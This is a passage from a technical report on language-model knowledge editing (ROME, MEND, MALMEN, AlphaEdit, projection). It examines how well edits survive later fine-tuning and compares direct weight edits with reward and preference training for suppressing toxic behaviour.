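| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Cheng and colleagues find that full fine-tuning removes 38% of the editing success on average across their zsRE experiments, and LoRA removes 29%. The effect of full fine-tuning differed greatly between models, leaving GPT-J's edits almost untouched but ruining Llama 2's. Even low scores after fine-tuning may overstate how much of the edits survived, because the zsRE questions have true answers, some of which a model may know without any edit. A score of 25% could therefore mean that nothing remains of the edits.

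MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. After fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, it kept 73% to 77% of its success on the same question set across four models with 1,000 edits each. Edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last better than edits to rare ones.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, the greatest loss is 25.27% of previously successful edits, for AlphaEdit on GPT-J. But the success rate in that configuration fell from 90% to 50%, which implies a loss of at least 44%, unless partly correct answers were counted differently in the two figures.

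Cheng and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the others, removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer. This is doubtful because the success rates they use for fine-tuning every layer of Llama 2, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to those their main results list for GPT2-XL. Their main results list 61% and 56.9% for Llama 2, slightly below the 66% and 57.8% left after fine-tuning only the edited layers.

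Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 inserted facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They removed fine-tuning texts that shared content words with the facts, so that the new data couldn't contradict or reinforce them. These are the shares that Llama3-8B still answered correctly after fine-tuning on instructions:

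| Editing method | Inserted facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

MALMEN, like MEND, trains a second network to calculate the edits. The pretrained facts dropped from 100% to about 80% during the editing and hardly changed afterwards, whereas the inserted facts started at 100% and fell during the later training. MALMEN's edits therefore look as durable as pretraining here, although they lost more in that later training. Survival also depended on the fine-tuning data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived worse than those of MALMEN and single-layer fine-tuning when the later data was web text, review classification or instructions, but best when it was short factual statements like the edits themselves.

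Facts inserted into GPT-2 XL with ROME faded sooner during further training than pretrained facts, even though the model gave the inserted answers a probability above 99%, against about 60% for pretrained answers. In a simplified model with one adjustable logit, the answers with higher probability would last longer. Pretrained facts are probably supported by many layers, whereas ROME's edit depends on one matrix receiving the right activation pattern.

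Later training can break that dependence in two ways. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the edited layer's response to the subject by

$$\Delta W\,k_* = -\eta \sum_t (k_t \cdot k_*)\, g_t$$

where $k_t$ is the activation pattern at token $t$ of the new data and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. If the new patterns are at right angles to $k_*$, the response doesn't change. This casts some doubt on Cheng and colleagues' explanation for AlphaEdit's fragility, which is that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Texts that don't use those directions can't write into them either, although common optimisers, which rescale each weight's step separately, blur the rule.

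Fine-tuning can also alter earlier layers, so the subject no longer produces $k_*$. In the two-neuron example, suppose the subject's pattern drifts from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). ROME's row vector (0.1, 0.9) then gives $0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55$, so only 55% of the edit takes effect even though the edited matrix is unchanged. This fits a result from Cheng and colleagues that doesn't depend on the doubtful comparison. When they froze the edited layers of Llama 2 and fine-tuned the rest, edit success still fell from 100% to 60% for 1,000 edits.

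It is also consistent with the results of Wen and Zhang's attempt to protect edits. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and fine-tuning only the layers after the 40th preserved inserted facts as well as pretrained ones. Training so few layers took longer and limits what the model can learn.

Later edits are a different kind of further training. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that, with existing methods, the first 500 facts inserted into Llama 3 had faded markedly by the time 5,000 had been inserted.

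### Inserted facts and removed behaviours

The removal of a fact can survive further training even when the insertion of its replacement doesn't, because removal only requires that the model not return to its old answer, while insertion requires it to keep giving one particular new answer. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. After two passes of fine-tuning on web text, "Apple" was no longer among the model's three most likely answers, but "Microsoft" hadn't come back, and the most likely answer was now "Intel". The insertion had largely failed, but the removal of "Microsoft" had lasted.

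Wen and Zhang found the same pattern across their ROME edits and conclude that the method erases old knowledge well. Holmov and colleagues' mask recovered most of the original answers, which is evidence against that conclusion. The fine-tuning data had nothing to do with Microsoft, so it did little to push the model back towards its old answer, whereas Holmov and colleagues trained their mask to restore old answers. Later training might push a model much harder towards an unwanted behaviour, for example if a company fine-tunes its model on bitter restaurant reviews.

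These experiments edited facts, so their survival rates may not apply to an edit against bitterness or abuse. Unlike ROME, a projection erases information from a value vector. Once the vector has gone from (3, 4) to (0, 4), its original toxic component of 3 can't be recovered from it. But its key vector still responds to the same contexts, and later training could restore the 3 across many neurons. If 3,000 active neurons each regain 0.001 in the toxic direction, their combined output at activation 1 is again 3. To test durability, one would have to fine-tune a projected model and a reward-trained model on the same data, starting from equal log-probabilities of the behaviour.

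### Direct edits compared with a weight-targeted reward

Direct edits let a developer control the direction of a change, which Anand and Getzen's bonus does not. A projection, for example, removes a specified component of a vector and leaves the rest alone. The bonus has no preferred direction even where an algorithm could optimise it, and when it is part of the reward, it supplies no expected push.

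Direct editing also gives better, though incomplete, control over the size of the change. The projection can remove only what is already in the weights, so it has a natural end point. ROME hits its target output exactly, but that target can be excessive. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited answer in GPT-2 XL had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the true answer before editing. A lower target probability might harm perplexity less, but the old answer could then remain more likely in some contexts.

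An edit also takes little computation. Wen and Zhang limited ROME's search for $v_*$ to 50 gradient steps per fact, and ProFS needs one pass over its sentence pairs and a matrix decomposition. Lee and colleagues had to generate thousands of text pairs for DPO, and PPO samples new texts throughout training. Much of the effort in direct editing goes instead into finding the right target and checking for damage elsewhere.

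Both approaches depend on which weights are chosen. Projecting the ten GPT-2 value vectors instead of rewarding their movement would not make them a better choice. A sound method for locating layers may also fail on a new model. Cheng and colleagues tried three choices of layers for a DeepSeek model, and the one based on causal tracing had a success rate of only 20% for 1,000 edits and 0.4% for 10,000.

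The best argument for reward and preference training is that they don't require knowing which weights to change, because every weight that affects the sampled or supplied texts can contribute. In Yang and colleagues' study, DPO achieved most of its effect outside the obviously toxic neurons, through activation shifts across the whole network that averaged 0.66% in Llama and 16.71% in Mistral, a combination nobody would choose by hand. Training also tests its changes together, so it can compensate when one layer counteracts the effect of another.

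The argument is weaker against calculated edits that cover the whole network. Yang and colleagues matched DPO without any training by using rules to adjust activations, although they did not change the weights. A distributed solution also has a drawback, since it can leave the original vectors usable, as Lee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium. A developer could combine the approaches by first projecting out the known directions and then using an ordinary output reward to suppress what remains. The reward would also reflect any damage from the projection that appeared in the model's sampled texts.
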